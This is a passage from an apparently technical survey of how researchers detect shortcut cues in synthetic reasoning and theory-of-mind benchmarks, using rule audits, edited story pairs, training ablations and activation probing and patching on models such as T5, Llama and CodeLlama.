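BERT's failure therefore does not extend to all transformers. GPT-5 writes out reasoning before it answers, and counting rules could not have given it a perfect score. It also had no training examples in this experiment to learn the generator's regularities from. Claude Opus 4.1's drop suggests that it depended on familiar words, but Roy and colleagues counted failed responses as "false", which may have contributed to the drop.

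Qwen3 may have gained most of its 73% accuracy from giving the more common answer. Roy and colleagues also measured how well each model separated true problems from false ones, regardless of the threshold it used to classify them, and Qwen3 did no better than chance.

### Generators with shortcut controls

Generators can remove some cues as they build each problem. *RobustLR* (2022) uses a modified version of Label-Priority. Because its logic includes negation, it can control how many statements in each problem are true and how many are false. It also has a third label, "unknown", and discards problems whose labels are too unevenly distributed.

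In ScaleLogic (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*), the solver gets a list of facts and rules and normally has to pick which of four statements follows from them. The generator starts with the four statements and works backwards, adding the rules and facts needed to prove each one. Each statement has only one proof. The generator then breaks three of the proofs by removing or altering one randomly chosen fact or rule in each.

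| Control in ScaleLogic | Cue that it should remove |
|---|---|
| All four statements share one list of facts and rules | Total number of facts or rules |
| Properties are random five-letter strings, new for each problem | Word meanings and words that go with one answer |
| Facts, rules and statements appear in random order | Position |
| The break can occur anywhere in a proof | A fixed place to look for the error |
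| Up to five extra rules that do not affect the answer | Sentences that stand out as unused |

Some wrong statements are still easy to rule out. In the simplest version, a proof of depth *D* consists of one fact and *D* rules, and the generator removes one of these *D* + 1 sentences. If it removes the last rule, the wrong statement's property usually appears nowhere in the list. The last rule is the one removed for half of the wrong statements at depth 1, but for only about 6% at depth 16. Rejecting a statement because its property is absent requires no chaining, but it is logically sound, so it is not a shortcut.

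Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on ScaleLogic, rewarding only correct final answers. In the version with the richest logic, models trained on deeper problems could solve deeper test problems, but even the best did no better than guessing at about three times their training depth. With so many cues removed, this pattern looks more like a reasoning procedure that breaks down on long proofs than reliance on statistical features.

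## Showing that a model relies on a cue

ScaleLogic's generator removes cues whether or not any model would have used them. To interpret a score on an existing benchmark, we need to know which cues the model actually used. Three claims are easy to confuse here, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The data contain a cue | A count showing that some feature goes with the answer | Biased answers to ExploreToM's yes/no questions |
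| A rule using the cue scores well | The rule's accuracy on questions nobody used to choose it | The program that scores 100% on ToM-bAbI without reading a name |
| A model's answers depend on the cue | A test that separates the cue from the correct answer | Rewritten premises in natural language inference |

The ExploreToM example comes from *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), whose training data excludes these questions because of the bias. Simple tests such as partial-input baselines can support only the first two claims. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, treats success on such a test as a reason to examine the benchmark rather than the model. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs" because they show only that a model might be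 ignoring part of its input.

### An audit of eight datasets

Zhong and colleagues looked for cues and rules in eight datasets about what characters believe, know and want. Their search for rules has four steps:

1. Draw a small sample of questions with their answers, spread evenly over question types, levels of nested belief and answers.
2. Ask a language model to suggest rules that might produce the answers, such as naming the last place an object was seen.
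3. Turn each rule into a short program and run it on questions outside the sample.
4. Accept the rule as a plausible shortcut if it beats the baseline *A*₀ by at least 20 points and the difference is statistically significant.

Suppose there are 200 held-out questions with four options each, and the most common answer is correct for 30% of them. Then *A*₀ = max(25%, 30%) = 30%. A rule that gets 104 questions right scores 52% and passes, while one that gets 96 right scores 48% and fails.

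A separate score measures word cues. Let *Y* be whether an answer option is correct and *Z* a simple feature of the option, such as whether it is long. Their mutual information is

*I*(*Z*;*Y*) = Σ *p*(*z*,*y*) log [*p*(*z*,*y*) / (*p*(*z*)*p*(*y*))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of *z* and *y*. Dividing by the entropy of *Y*, which is the uncertainty about *Y* before anyone looks at *Z*, gives a number from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Zhong and colleagues average this number over several features and flag a dataset if the average is at least 0.15.

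For example, take 50 correct and 50 wrong options, where 40 of the correct ones are long but only 10 of the wrong ones are. The four combinations have probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and each would be 0.25 if length and correctness were unrelated. With logarithms to base 2,

*I* = 0.8 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28.

The entropy of *Y* is 1, because half the options are correct, so the normalized score is also 0.28.

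The audit flagged four of the eight datasets:

| Dataset | Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Name the object's place when the outermost character leaves | 95% |
| ExploreToM | Name the only or most prominent room, or the last container mentioned | 87% |
| FANToM | Two word-matching rules | 86% where they apply |
| ToMi | Name the last container if the question has "really" or "now", and the first if it has "beginning" | 75% |

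It did not flag OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM or MuMA-ToM. Zhong and colleagues conclude that questions about beliefs, which require only keeping track of events, are more prone to shortcuts than questions about intentions. But OpenToM also includes questions about where characters think objects are, so a benchmark can contain such questions without being flagged.

### What the thresholds miss

How hard it is to beat the baseline by 20 points depends on the dataset. Hi-ToM has 15 answer options, so chance is 6.7%, and a rule could pass with 26.7% accuracy if no answer is especially common. On a dataset where one answer is correct 85% of the time, even a perfect rule beats the baseline by only 15 points and fails.

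In the simplest case, the word-cue threshold is about as strict as the rule threshold. With equal numbers of correct and wrong options and one symmetrical feature, a score of 0.15 corresponds to classifying 72% of the options correctly. But averaging can hide a strong cue. A feature that predicted every answer would score 1, but its average with six useless features would be 0.14, just below the threshold. Scoring features separately would also miss cues that work only in combination, like the pairs of code words that Feng and colleagues added to SNLI.

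An accepted rule may also be sound. In ToMi, the last container is where the object really is, and the first is where it was at the beginning, so the two rules give correct answers to the reality and memory questions. These questions make up only a third of ToMi, so the 75% presumably also includes some belief questions, which are the only ones that could reveal a shortcut.

Zhong and colleagues also acknowledge that their audit may have missed some shortcuts. A dataset may have no flag only because the language model did not generate a good enough rule.

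### Is the Hi-ToM rule a shortcut?

He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HI-TOM*, spread the correct answers over the whole story, with 19% to 29% in each quarter, so that always naming an early or a late place would not work. But the characters start in the same room and leave one after another, and the order in which they leave is also a cue to the answer.

In one of their sample stories, five characters are in a workshop with a pear in a red chest. Emma moves the pear to a blue suitcase and leaves. Charlotte and Benjamin leave. Aiden moves the pear to a blue crate and leaves, and Isabella moves it back to the red chest and leaves. Leaving aside some false claims that characters make at the end, the answers are:

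| Question | Correct answer | Place when the outermost character leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Emma think Isabella thinks the pear is? | blue suitcase | blue suitcase |
| Where does Isabella think Emma thinks the pear is? | blue suitcase | red chest |

The outermost character is the one named first. The rule fails on the second question because Isabella saw Emma leave before the later moves. The rule is therefore a shortcut, as Zhong and colleagues use the term.

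With a small change, it becomes valid for stories like this one. It should name the object's place when the *first* of the named characters leaves, because nobody knows anything about that character's later beliefs except that the character missed everything after leaving. This version ignores most of the story but follows from its logic, as long as nobody returns or passes on information. It would fail on ToM-bAbI's second-order stories, where Sally comes back, and on some Hi-ToM stories with conversations.

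The 95% is surprising if the rule uses the outermost character. Each character has an even chance of moving the object before leaving, and He and colleagues choose the characters in each question at random. A rough calculation then suggests that the rule should get only about half of the fourth-order questions right, but Zhong and colleagues report 99% for third- and fourth-order questions. Their program may have looked for the earliest exit instead, or their questions may not have named characters at random.

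### Indirect evidence from a trained model

A rule's 99% score does not show that any model follows the rule. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, looked for signs that a 7-billion-parameter language model was following such a rule. They trained the model on Hi-ToM questions with up to three nested beliefs and found that it did better on harder questions, including fourth-order questions, which were not in its training data.

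The last column below is an estimate for an even cruder rule. The rule always answers with the place where the object was when the first character in the story left, regardless of which character the question is about. The estimate assumes that stories contain no conversations, and it ignores objects that return to an earlier place.

| Nested beliefs | Before training | After training | First-exit rule (estimate) |
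|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8% | 73.3% | 39% |
| 2 | 48.3% | 77.5% | 61% |
| 3 | 29.2% | 86.7% | 78% |
| 4 | 34.2% | 94.2% | 90% |

Sarangi and Salam argue that a model that understood beliefs should find deeper nesting harder, so this one must have exploited some pattern in the templates. The first-exit rule shows how such a pattern could arise, because the first character to leave usually appears in questions that name four of the five characters but not in questions that name only one.

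But the model cannot have used this rule alone, because it scored 73.3% on first-order questions. It may have learned to look for the earliest exit among the named characters, which is valid reasoning here, and found that exit more easily when it came first in the story. The order of difficulty is a good reason to test the model further, but it does not show which rule the model used.

### Edited story pairs

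A direct test uses stories in which the cue and the correct answer come apart. Suppose a model might be answering "Where is the football?" with the last place mentioned. Small edits to one story can test this:

| Edit | Story | Correct answer | Last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mary goes to the kitchen. Mary picks up the football. John goes to the office. Mary goes to the garden. | garden | garden |
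| Change the cue only | Mary goes to the kitchen. Mary picks up the football. Mary goes to the garden. John goes to the office. | garden | office |
| Change the answer only | Mary goes to the kitchen. Mary picks up the football. Mary drops the football. John goes to the office. Mary goes to the garden. | kitchen | garden |
| Change neither | Mary goes to the kitchen. Mary picks up the football. John goes to the bedroom. Mary goes to the garden. | garden | garden |

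If the model's answers match the last column over many such stories, it relies on the last place mentioned or on something that changes with it. Other wrong answers suggest a different problem. The last edit is a control, since a model that often changes its answer after this edit is sensitive to edits in general.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) developed this idea for ten existing datasets. A *contrast set* is a group of slightly edited versions of one test example, usually with correct answers that differ from the original's. The edits should be small enough to leave any existing cues in place. The strictest score, *contrast consistency*, counts a set only if the model answers the original and every edited version correctly.

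Models did worse on the edited examples in all ten datasets. On four of them, Gardner and colleagues also tested themselves, to check whether the edits had just made the questions harder:

| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Perspectrum (arguments) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
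| Quoref (references in a passage) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a described cause) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

On film reviews, people did almost equally well on both versions, so added difficulty cannot explain the model's drop. On Quoref, people lost 7 points and the model lost 15, so part of the model's drop may come from harder questions. Gardner and colleagues also stress that a contrast set can only reveal failures. A model that passes may still rely on a cue that nobody edited.

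They edited the examples by hand, usually in one to three minutes each, because an automatic edit that changes the answer normally requires a program that can already do the task. In a story benchmark, the simulator that produced the stories is such a program, so the benchmark's designers can change an event, recompute the answer and produce thousands of pairs with little effort.

Edits can introduce new cues, so the edited examples need checking too. Srikanth and Rudinger ran a simple word-based model on their edited SNLI examples, and it scored only 16%, so the words alone did not give away the new answers.

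Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite stories so that the answer changed, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike". From accuracy on the original stories, *A*_orig, and on the rewritten ones, *A*_cf, they calculated a lower bound on how often a model that was right about the original was also right about the rewrite:

(*A*_orig + *A*_cf − 1) / *A*_orig.

If a model gets 90 of 100 originals and 80 of 100 rewrites right, it must get both versions right in at least 70 pairs, which is 78% of the originals it got right. The bound is useless for weak models, because one that scores 45% and 46% gets a bound of zero even if it answers both versions of many stories correctly. Counting the pairs directly avoids this. Zhong and colleagues also found that many of their trained model's remaining errors came from rewrites with an unclear answer, a problem that a simulator would largely avoid.

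### Why accuracy and cue strength are not enough

The replacement test that Elazar and colleagues used takes less work, because a program can pick the replacements at random. On MNLI, another natural language inference dataset, a model should have changed its label to "neither" when the premise was replaced with an unrelated one. T5-large, a pretrained transformer, did so only 71.5% of the time. After such mismatched pairs were added to its training data, it did so 99.7% of the time. Its accuracy on the ordinary test questions was 89.3% both with and without the added pairs, so ordinary accuracy did not show how much the model depended on the premise.

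The strength of a cue also doesn't reliably predict whether models use it. A model could do well on both MNLI and SQuAD2.0 (a version of SQuAD with some unanswerable questions) when given only part of the input. Models trained on the full MNLI examples often ignored a replaced premise, but those trained on SQuAD2.0 detected a mismatched passage at least 97% of the time.

Elazar and colleagues point out that random replacement can miss word matching. An unrelated premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so a model that only matches words would also answer "neither" and pass the test. Small edits to stories detect word matching better because most of the words stay the same.

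Designers of generated stories can also build comparisons into the test. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) uses false-belief questions whose two possible answers are colours given in random order. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 28% on second-order questions, below the 50% expected from guessing, because it tended to name the real colour. It scored 94% in a version with only one colour, where it could answer by copying that colour.

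### A causal audit of synthetic training data

Edited pairs test whether a trained model relies on a cue, but they do not show why. To find out whether the training data caused the reliance, researchers can train one copy of a model on the original data and another on data without the cue. The two datasets should be the same size and difficulty, because removing a cue may also remove useful examples, as in the experiment by Lai and colleagues, or make the problems harder, as in the balanced logic problems.

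*When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) reported an experiment of this kind on GooseReason-0.7M, a set of 700,000 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, programming and other technical subjects. For each question, the dataset's makers hid a passage from a real document and had a language model write plausible but wrong replacements. The correct option is therefore always the only one taken from the original document, and a model could learn to recognize original text instead of solving the problem.

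Xin first tested whether a classifier could detect the difference. The classifier received five statistics about each option, such as how many rare words it contained and how much its sentence lengths varied, but nothing about its meaning. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random correct option above a random wrong one, was 0.562 overall, 0.584 for mathematics and 0.583 for other technical subjects. Guessing would give 0.5, so the cue was detectable but weak.

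The classifier scored 0.416 on code questions. Xin examined ten of them and found that every wrong option was the correct code with one small change, such as "<" turned into ">". This explains why the classifier found no useful cue, but nearly identical options should give a score of about 0.5. Perhaps near-copies with opposite labels ended up in both the training and test data, which would push the score below chance.

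Xin next made a control dataset by having a language model rewrite every option, correct or wrong. The model paraphrased ordinary text, but in code it changed only variable names, comments and formatting, because paraphrasing the code might have corrected its deliberate errors. The order of the options stayed the same. Xin then trained two copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, one on each dataset, with 1,000 questions per subject and rewards for correct answers.

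Both models took three versions of a 900-question test:

- The original version kept all options unchanged.
- The neutralized version used the rewritten options.
- The adversarial version was the neutralized one with a single wrong option restored to its original wording.

If a model relied on the cue, the restored option should attract it and lower its accuracy. Xin therefore measured the drop from the neutralized to the adversarial version:

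| Trained on | Original | Neutralized | Adversarial | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 28.3% | 21.2% | 19.1% | 2.1 points |
| Rewritten data | 29.9% | 23.3% | 20.7% | 2.7 points |

The drop was no larger for the model trained on the original data, except in the mixed technical subjects, where it was slightly larger, at 6.3 points against 5.0. Xin concludes that a cue can be detectable without a model exploiting it.

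The design is a good template, but the result is weak evidence that training on the original data did not increase reliance. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so neither model had learned much. Xin trained each model only once, for 60 steps, and the overall difference between the drops is about five questions.

The adversarial version also has a problem, because a language model wrote the restored option too. A model that had learned to prefer original text would therefore have no particular reason to choose it. A better test would include a wrong option taken from a real document. The neutralized version offers a partial check, because it removes the original text from the correct option. Accuracy fell by 7.1 points for the model trained on the original data and by 6.6 for the other, so this comparison shows no clear difference either.

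### A procedure for benchmark builders

The table combines these methods and puts the resource-intensive training experiment last. Steps 1 to 3 concern the benchmark, and steps 4 to 6 concern a particular model.

| Step | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count how often each answer, word and position goes with the correct answer | Which simple cues the data contain | That there are no combined cues, or that a model uses any of them |
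| 2. Write simple rules, with a language model's help, and score them on new stories | How well a model could do with those rules | That the rules are invalid, or that no better ones exist |
| 3. Search for valid stories on which a successful rule fails | That the rule is a shortcut | That the rule is always correct, if the search finds nothing |
| 4. Use the simulator to edit the cue, the answer or neither | Whether this model's answers follow the cue | That the model performs the intended inference |
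| 5. Give the edited stories to people or a reliable solver | Whether the edits made the stories harder or unclear | Why the model fails |
| 6. Train copies of the model with and without the cue, using matched data and several runs | Whether the cue in the training data increased reliance on it | What would happen with another model or longer training |

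## What models compute while answering

Editing a story can show that a model's answers follow a cue, but not how the model arrives at them. To learn how, researchers examine its *activations*, the lists of numbers that a network calculates for each word at each layer. If a model keeps track of a football in a story, its activations should contain the football's current location, and altering that information should alter the answer. Researchers know what procedure the hand-built BERT that solves SimpleLogic uses because its makers put it there, but they have to find the procedure in a trained model.

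### Reading and swapping activations

Take two stories, each followed by the question "Where is the football?"

- Story A: Mary picks up the football. Mary goes to the garden.
- Story B: Mary picks up the football. Mary goes to the office.

*Probing* means reading a fact from a model's activations with a small classifier. Researchers run the model on many stories about a football, save the activations at one word and layer, and train the classifier to predict the football's location from them. Then they test it on new stories. The classifier has to be simple, because a powerful one might learn to work out the location by itself. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

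*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information in its activations to answer. Researchers run the model on story B, where the answer is "office", and save some activations. They then run it on story A, where the answer is "garden", and overwrite the corresponding activations with the saved ones. If the answer changes to "office", the copied activations affect the answer. Copying the activations for the word "office" at the first layer is much like editing the story, so it would prove little. Researchers therefore repeat the swap at many words and layers to trace where the information goes.

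Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, express the effect as a fraction. Let *D* be the log-probability of "office" minus that of "garden". The effect is

(*D*_patched − *D*_A) / (*D*_B − *D*_A).

If *D* is −4 for story A, 4 for story B and 2 after patching, the effect is 6/8 = 0.75. A value of 0 means patching changed nothing, and 1 means the model answered as it would for story B.

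### Beakers that rarely change

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether BART and T5 track the changing state of the things a text describes. One of their datasets, Alchemy, describes seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. They trained each model to predict the next instruction, then trained a probe to predict a beaker's current contents from the activations for the words that first described that beaker. BART and T5 process the input in both directions, so the activations for those words can reflect the instructions that come after them.

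The probe on T5 was correct for 75.5% of beakers. Assuming that no beaker ever changes would be correct for 62.7%, and a probe on an untrained network was correct for 64.9%. In a second dataset, taken from a text adventure game, the probe was correct for 96.9% of objects and pairs of objects.

The researchers also patched activations. They ran T5 on a story in which beaker 1 had been drained, then replaced the activations for beaker 2 with those from a story in which beaker 2 had been drained. If T5 treated both beakers as empty, it should stop generating instructions that need liquid from either. The instructions it generated were consistent with both beakers being empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original stories.

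In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) object that few of these test items require tracking. In Alchemy, 62.7% of the beakers still had their original contents, and another 24.9% had been emptied, which can be inferred from a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker". The probe scored 86.8% on these easy items and 3.1% on the remaining 12.4%.

The 3.1% score is weaker evidence against tracking than it looks. "Unchanged" and "empty" are both wrong on every remaining item, so a probe that falls back on either when unsure will score very low. These items can also require arithmetic and knowledge of how colours mix. Still, the score leaves almost no evidence of tracking. The game data has a similar problem, since always giving the most common answer to each statement, without reading the story, is right 88.5% of the time. Kim and Schuster also point out that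 the patched stories always involved draining a beaker, so the experiment may show only the effect of the word "drain". T5 may still have tracked the liquids, but these stories could not show that it did.

### The box task

Kim and Schuster designed a task with fewer such cues. A program puts everyday objects into seven boxes, at most three to a box, and then generates 12 operations that put in, remove or move objects. No operation simply empties a box. After each operation, the model has to list the contents of each box. Here is part of one story:

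| Event | Contents of Box 6 |
|---|---|
| Start | glass, knife |
| Move the glass from Box 6 to Box 4 | knife |
| Put the gift into Box 5 | knife |
| Move the guitar from Box 2 to Box 6 | guitar, knife |

Most operations do not change a given box, so Kim and Schuster reported accuracy separately for changed and unchanged boxes. They compared the models with a baseline that randomly chooses up to three objects from the clauses that mention the box.

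GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, mostly repeated the boxes' initial contents. Of the three models, only GPT-3.5 consistently beat the baseline on changed boxes, and it got more than a quarter of them exactly right after seven operations. It also did fairly well when the two solved examples in its prompt used different wording from the test, so it was probably not just completing a familiar sentence pattern. GPT-4 did considerably better than GPT-3.5.

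Kim and Schuster suggest that training on program code helps, because the GPT-3.5 models had all seen a lot of code and the weaker GPT-3 models had not. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) followed this up with open models on the same box task. But Drożdż and Heilbron found that a model with only 410 million parameters reached human-level accuracy on questions about where an object ended up in stories about tidying a room. Their test is easier, because the model only has to give the right place a higher probability than a wrong one. They also found that training models to follow instructions raised accuracy on written answers by up to 52 points but did not raise accuracy on the probability comparison. Some failures on the box task may therefore come from trouble producing the answer rather than from losing track of the objects.

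Small models can also learn the box task. After training on it, T5 was almost perfect on new stories of the same kind. When trained only on stories with at most two operations, it still got over 45% of longer stories right, but it did no better than the baseline when the longer stories were also worded differently. In another version of the task, an operation could say "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6" without naming the objects. Nearly all of T5's errors in this version were on questions that depended on such operations, which cannot be answered by collecting the objects named alongside a box.

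### Looking back for who filled what

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used patching to trace a whole chain of steps. In one of its stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. Unless the story says that a character can see the other, that character knows only about their own container, and the correct answer about the other container is "unknown". Llama-3-70B, a large open language model, answered 95% of such questions correctly, and 92% when the story stated who could see whom.

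The model seems to mark each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. To answer, it first finds the mark of the right drink and only later the drink itself, much as a library catalogue gives a shelf number before anyone fetches the book. Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a *lookback*. The model has 80 layers, and the steps overlap:

| Layers | Step |
|---|---|
| 20–34 | The activations for each name and container hold its mark |
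| 33–38 | The activations for each drink hold its own mark and those of its character and container |
| By 34 | The marks of Carla and the cup reach the end of the prompt |
| 34–52 | The end of the prompt holds the mark of the matching drink, "second" |
| 52–56 | The model uses this mark to retrieve "coffee" |

The best evidence comes from copying activations between runs on two stories. In the other story, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea", the first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at the end of this prompt into the original run. After layer 56, this changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 test cases, as expected if the activations already held the word. Between layers 34 and 52, it consistently changed the answer to "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but not the answer in either run. The copied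 activations must have represented something like "the first drink", which matching words between the question and the story would not explain.

When the story includes a sentence stating that Bob can observe Carla, the model makes an additional lookback, to that sentence. Swapping activations from such a story into one where Bob can't observe Carla changes the answer about Carla's cup from "unknown" to the drink. Prakash and colleagues think that this lookback retrieves Carla's mark, but they can't confirm this using stories with only two characters.

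This is good evidence for a systematic method, but the stories are very simple. Each container is filled only once, so a character may be ignorant but never holds an outdated belief. The prompt also states explicitly when a character should have a belief. The researchers found similar steps at similar layers for BigToM, which does include false beliefs, but the model stored the information in quite different parts of its activations, and the BigToM stories did not allow all the tests. With three characters, none of the three models they studied reliably answered questions about who could see whom. The method may therefore be only part of what a model needs for Sally-Anne stories.

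### A real procedure with a heuristic inside

The drinks never move, so a model does not have to update anything. To study updating on its own, Li, Guo and Andreas trained small language models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families to give the order of three or five objects after each of up to 100 shuffles.

The models learned one of two methods, neither of which applies the shuffles one at a time. The *associative* method combines neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. Each layer doubles the number of shuffles covered, so seven layers are enough for 100. This works because (*a*₁*a*₂)(*a*₃*a*₄) gives the same result as applying the four shuffles in turn.

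The other method begins with a heuristic. Any shuffle is equivalent to a series of swaps of two objects, and the number of swaps is either always even or always odd. This is called its *parity*. The parity of the whole sequence is the sum of the individual parities, modulo 2, and it rules out half of the possible orders:

| Total number of swaps | Possible orders, starting from ABC |
|---|---|
| Even | ABC, BCA, CAB |
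| Odd | ACB, BAC, CBA |

Models with the heuristic compute the parity in their early layers, then use something like the associative method to choose among the remaining orders. Probing and patching indicated the same method for each model. In models with the heuristic, a probe could recover the parity from early layers, and patching the middle layers produced orders with the wrong parity. In the other models, a probe could recover the parity only from the last layer or not at all.

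Parity is always correct, so it is not a shortcut, but it only partly determines the order. The models that used it seem to have learned a fragile way to work out the rest. On sequences longer than those in training, they still got the parity right after they had begun to get the order wrong. Models that used the purely associative method generally remained accurate on longer sequences. Both kinds were accurate at the training length, so an ordinary test at that length would not have revealed the difference.

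Even the order of the training examples could determine which method a model learned. Li, Guo and Andreas could also influence this by training models on parity first. Pretrained Pythia models usually learned the associative method, but learned the other method after this training. They caution that other procedures could produce the same patterns, and that models may not use these methods for situations described in ordinary language.

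### When the premises change order

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can chain steps without writing them down. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on arithmetic problems such as "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, what is c?" All calculations were modulo 23, so random guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

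When every training problem listed its steps in the order of calculation, the model scored 100% on problems with up to five steps, 99% on six and nearly 90% on seven. Patching showed that the model computed each intermediate result at the end of its step and passed it to the next step in a deeper layer. To check this, the researchers stopped the model from using anything outside the current step, and its accuracy collapsed. Accuracy recovered quickly once the model could use the previous step again.

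They then trained a model on the same problems with the steps shuffled. Accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%, even when the test problems were in order. What mattered was how often a problem subtracted a variable, as in "b = 3 − a". The table shows accuracy in per cent for problems in order:

| Steps | No variables subtracted | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 83 | 35 | | |
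| 4 | 100 | 33 | 8 | 12 | |
| 5 | 92 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that this model adds and subtracts the numbers as written. For the problem above, this gives the correct answer, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, regardless of the order of the steps. But if b = 3 − a, the signs of 6 and 2 have to be reversed, so the model's method gives the wrong answer. The low scores on four- and five-step problems fit this shortcut well.

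The 83% result is inconsistent with a model that only chained the numbers, which would fail almost every problem with a subtracted variable. This model must have been able to handle a single reversal in a short problem, probably by combining the shortcut with some real calculation that failed on longer problems. The model trained on ordered steps never needed to look up a variable by name, because the value always came from the previous step, so it would presumably fail on shuffled problems.

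GPT-4o showed the same pattern on three-step problems when Lin and colleagues told it to answer immediately. Its accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. The order of the steps made less difference. They could not examine its activations, so the evidence that it used the shortcut is indirect. The result does not apply to models that write out their steps.

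### How a language model empties a box

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, returned to the box task with both methods, mainly on CodeLlama-13B. They probed the activations at the last word of the prompt, "Box 1 contains the". A probe for whether an object was in Box 1 was right nearly 90% of the time (chance was 50%), but a probe for which box each object was in was right less than 30% of the time (chance was about 12%). If the model applied the operations in turn, one would expect earlier layers to represent the earlier contents of Box 1, but they could not find those contents there.

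The model apparently gathers the relevant objects from the whole text at once, only after the question appears, rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes. Tang and colleagues suspect this is possible because the operations name the objects, unlike the shuffles that Li, Guo and Andreas used.

Removing an object is harder to do this way. The model seems to attach a "removed" tag to the object, which makes it less likely to appear in the answer. A probe could read this tag from the activations for both the object and the box number in the instruction, more accurately from the box number. But erasing the tag at the object brought the object back into the answer, while erasing it at the box number had no effect.

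A tag on the object alone removes it from every box. That is a shortcut that works in Kim and Schuster's stories, where no two boxes contain the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 stories of each of three new kinds on which it should fail, and measured how often the model wrongly left the object out:

| New kind of story | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
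| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach into Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The hat stories are a doubtful test because Box 0 has no hat, so a reader might think the box number is a mistake. The other two kinds of story are clear, and the smaller model failed on them more than half the time. Erasing the tag restored the missing pill in about three-quarters of the failures in both models. It worked for the peach in only 24% of CodeLlama's failures, probably because the model also has to determine which operation came last.

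## Test sets that combine skills learned separately

Tang and colleagues could write stories on which the "removed" tag fails because they had already found the tag inside the model. Benchmark designers rarely know which rule a model has learned, so they need test stories on which many possible shortcuts would fail. An in-distribution test does not provide such stories.

In a *compositional split*, every element of the test stories also appears in the training stories, but some combinations of elements appear only in the test stories. Researchers call success on these new combinations *compositional generalization*.

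### Pronouns and a carried object

Take a model trained on two bAbI tasks. Task 2 asks where objects are, and its sentences name the person who acts. Task 11 has pronouns, but only in stories where people walk around and never pick anything up. The test then includes this story:

1. John goes to the garden.
2. John picks up the milk.
3. Following that, he goes to the office.
4. Where is the milk?

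The milk is in the office, and a model that can follow objects and resolve pronouns has the skills to answer correctly. But a model can also solve both training tasks with a shortcut, by resolving pronouns only when the question is about a person. When the question is about a carried object, the shortcut gives the place in the last sentence that mentions the carrier by name, which in the new story is "garden". Testing on more stories from tasks 2 and 11 would not expose the shortcut, however many were used.

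Tamari and colleagues built tests of this kind with Dyna-bAbI, a rewritten bAbI generator that users control through a configuration file. They describe each task by its concept set *C* = *E* ∪ *L* ∪ *Q*, where *E* is the set of events, *L* the set of special language features and *Q* the set of question types:

| | Events | Language | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 2 | move, grab, drop | no special features | Where is the object? |
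| Task 11 | move | pronouns | Where is the person? |
| Combined test | move, grab, drop | pronouns | Where is the object? |

With *M* training tasks, the test has to meet two conditions:

*C*_test ≠ *C*ⁱ_train for every *i*, and *C*_test = *C*¹_train ∪ … ∪ *C*ᴹ_train.

The first means that no single training task has the same concepts as the test. The second means that the test contains all the training concepts and nothing new. The real test sets are slightly narrower, because the combined test above leaves out questions about people.

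These conditions apply to the test set as a whole, so an individual question may still be familiar. For example, if the pronoun in a story refers to someone unconnected with the milk, task 2 skills are enough to answer a question about the milk. Tamari and colleagues therefore record the kinds of events and language in each question's supporting facts, to show whether that question requires a new combination.

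### Choosing the combinations automatically

Tamari and colleagues chose their combinations by hand, whereas Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) used a program in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. They call the individual rules that generate questions *atoms* and the ways of combining them *compounds*. If the training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then "Who produced Inception?" has familiar atoms in a new compound.

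The program assigns examples to the training or test set one at a time, so that the atoms are about equally common in both and the compounds differ as much as possible. It measures the difference as

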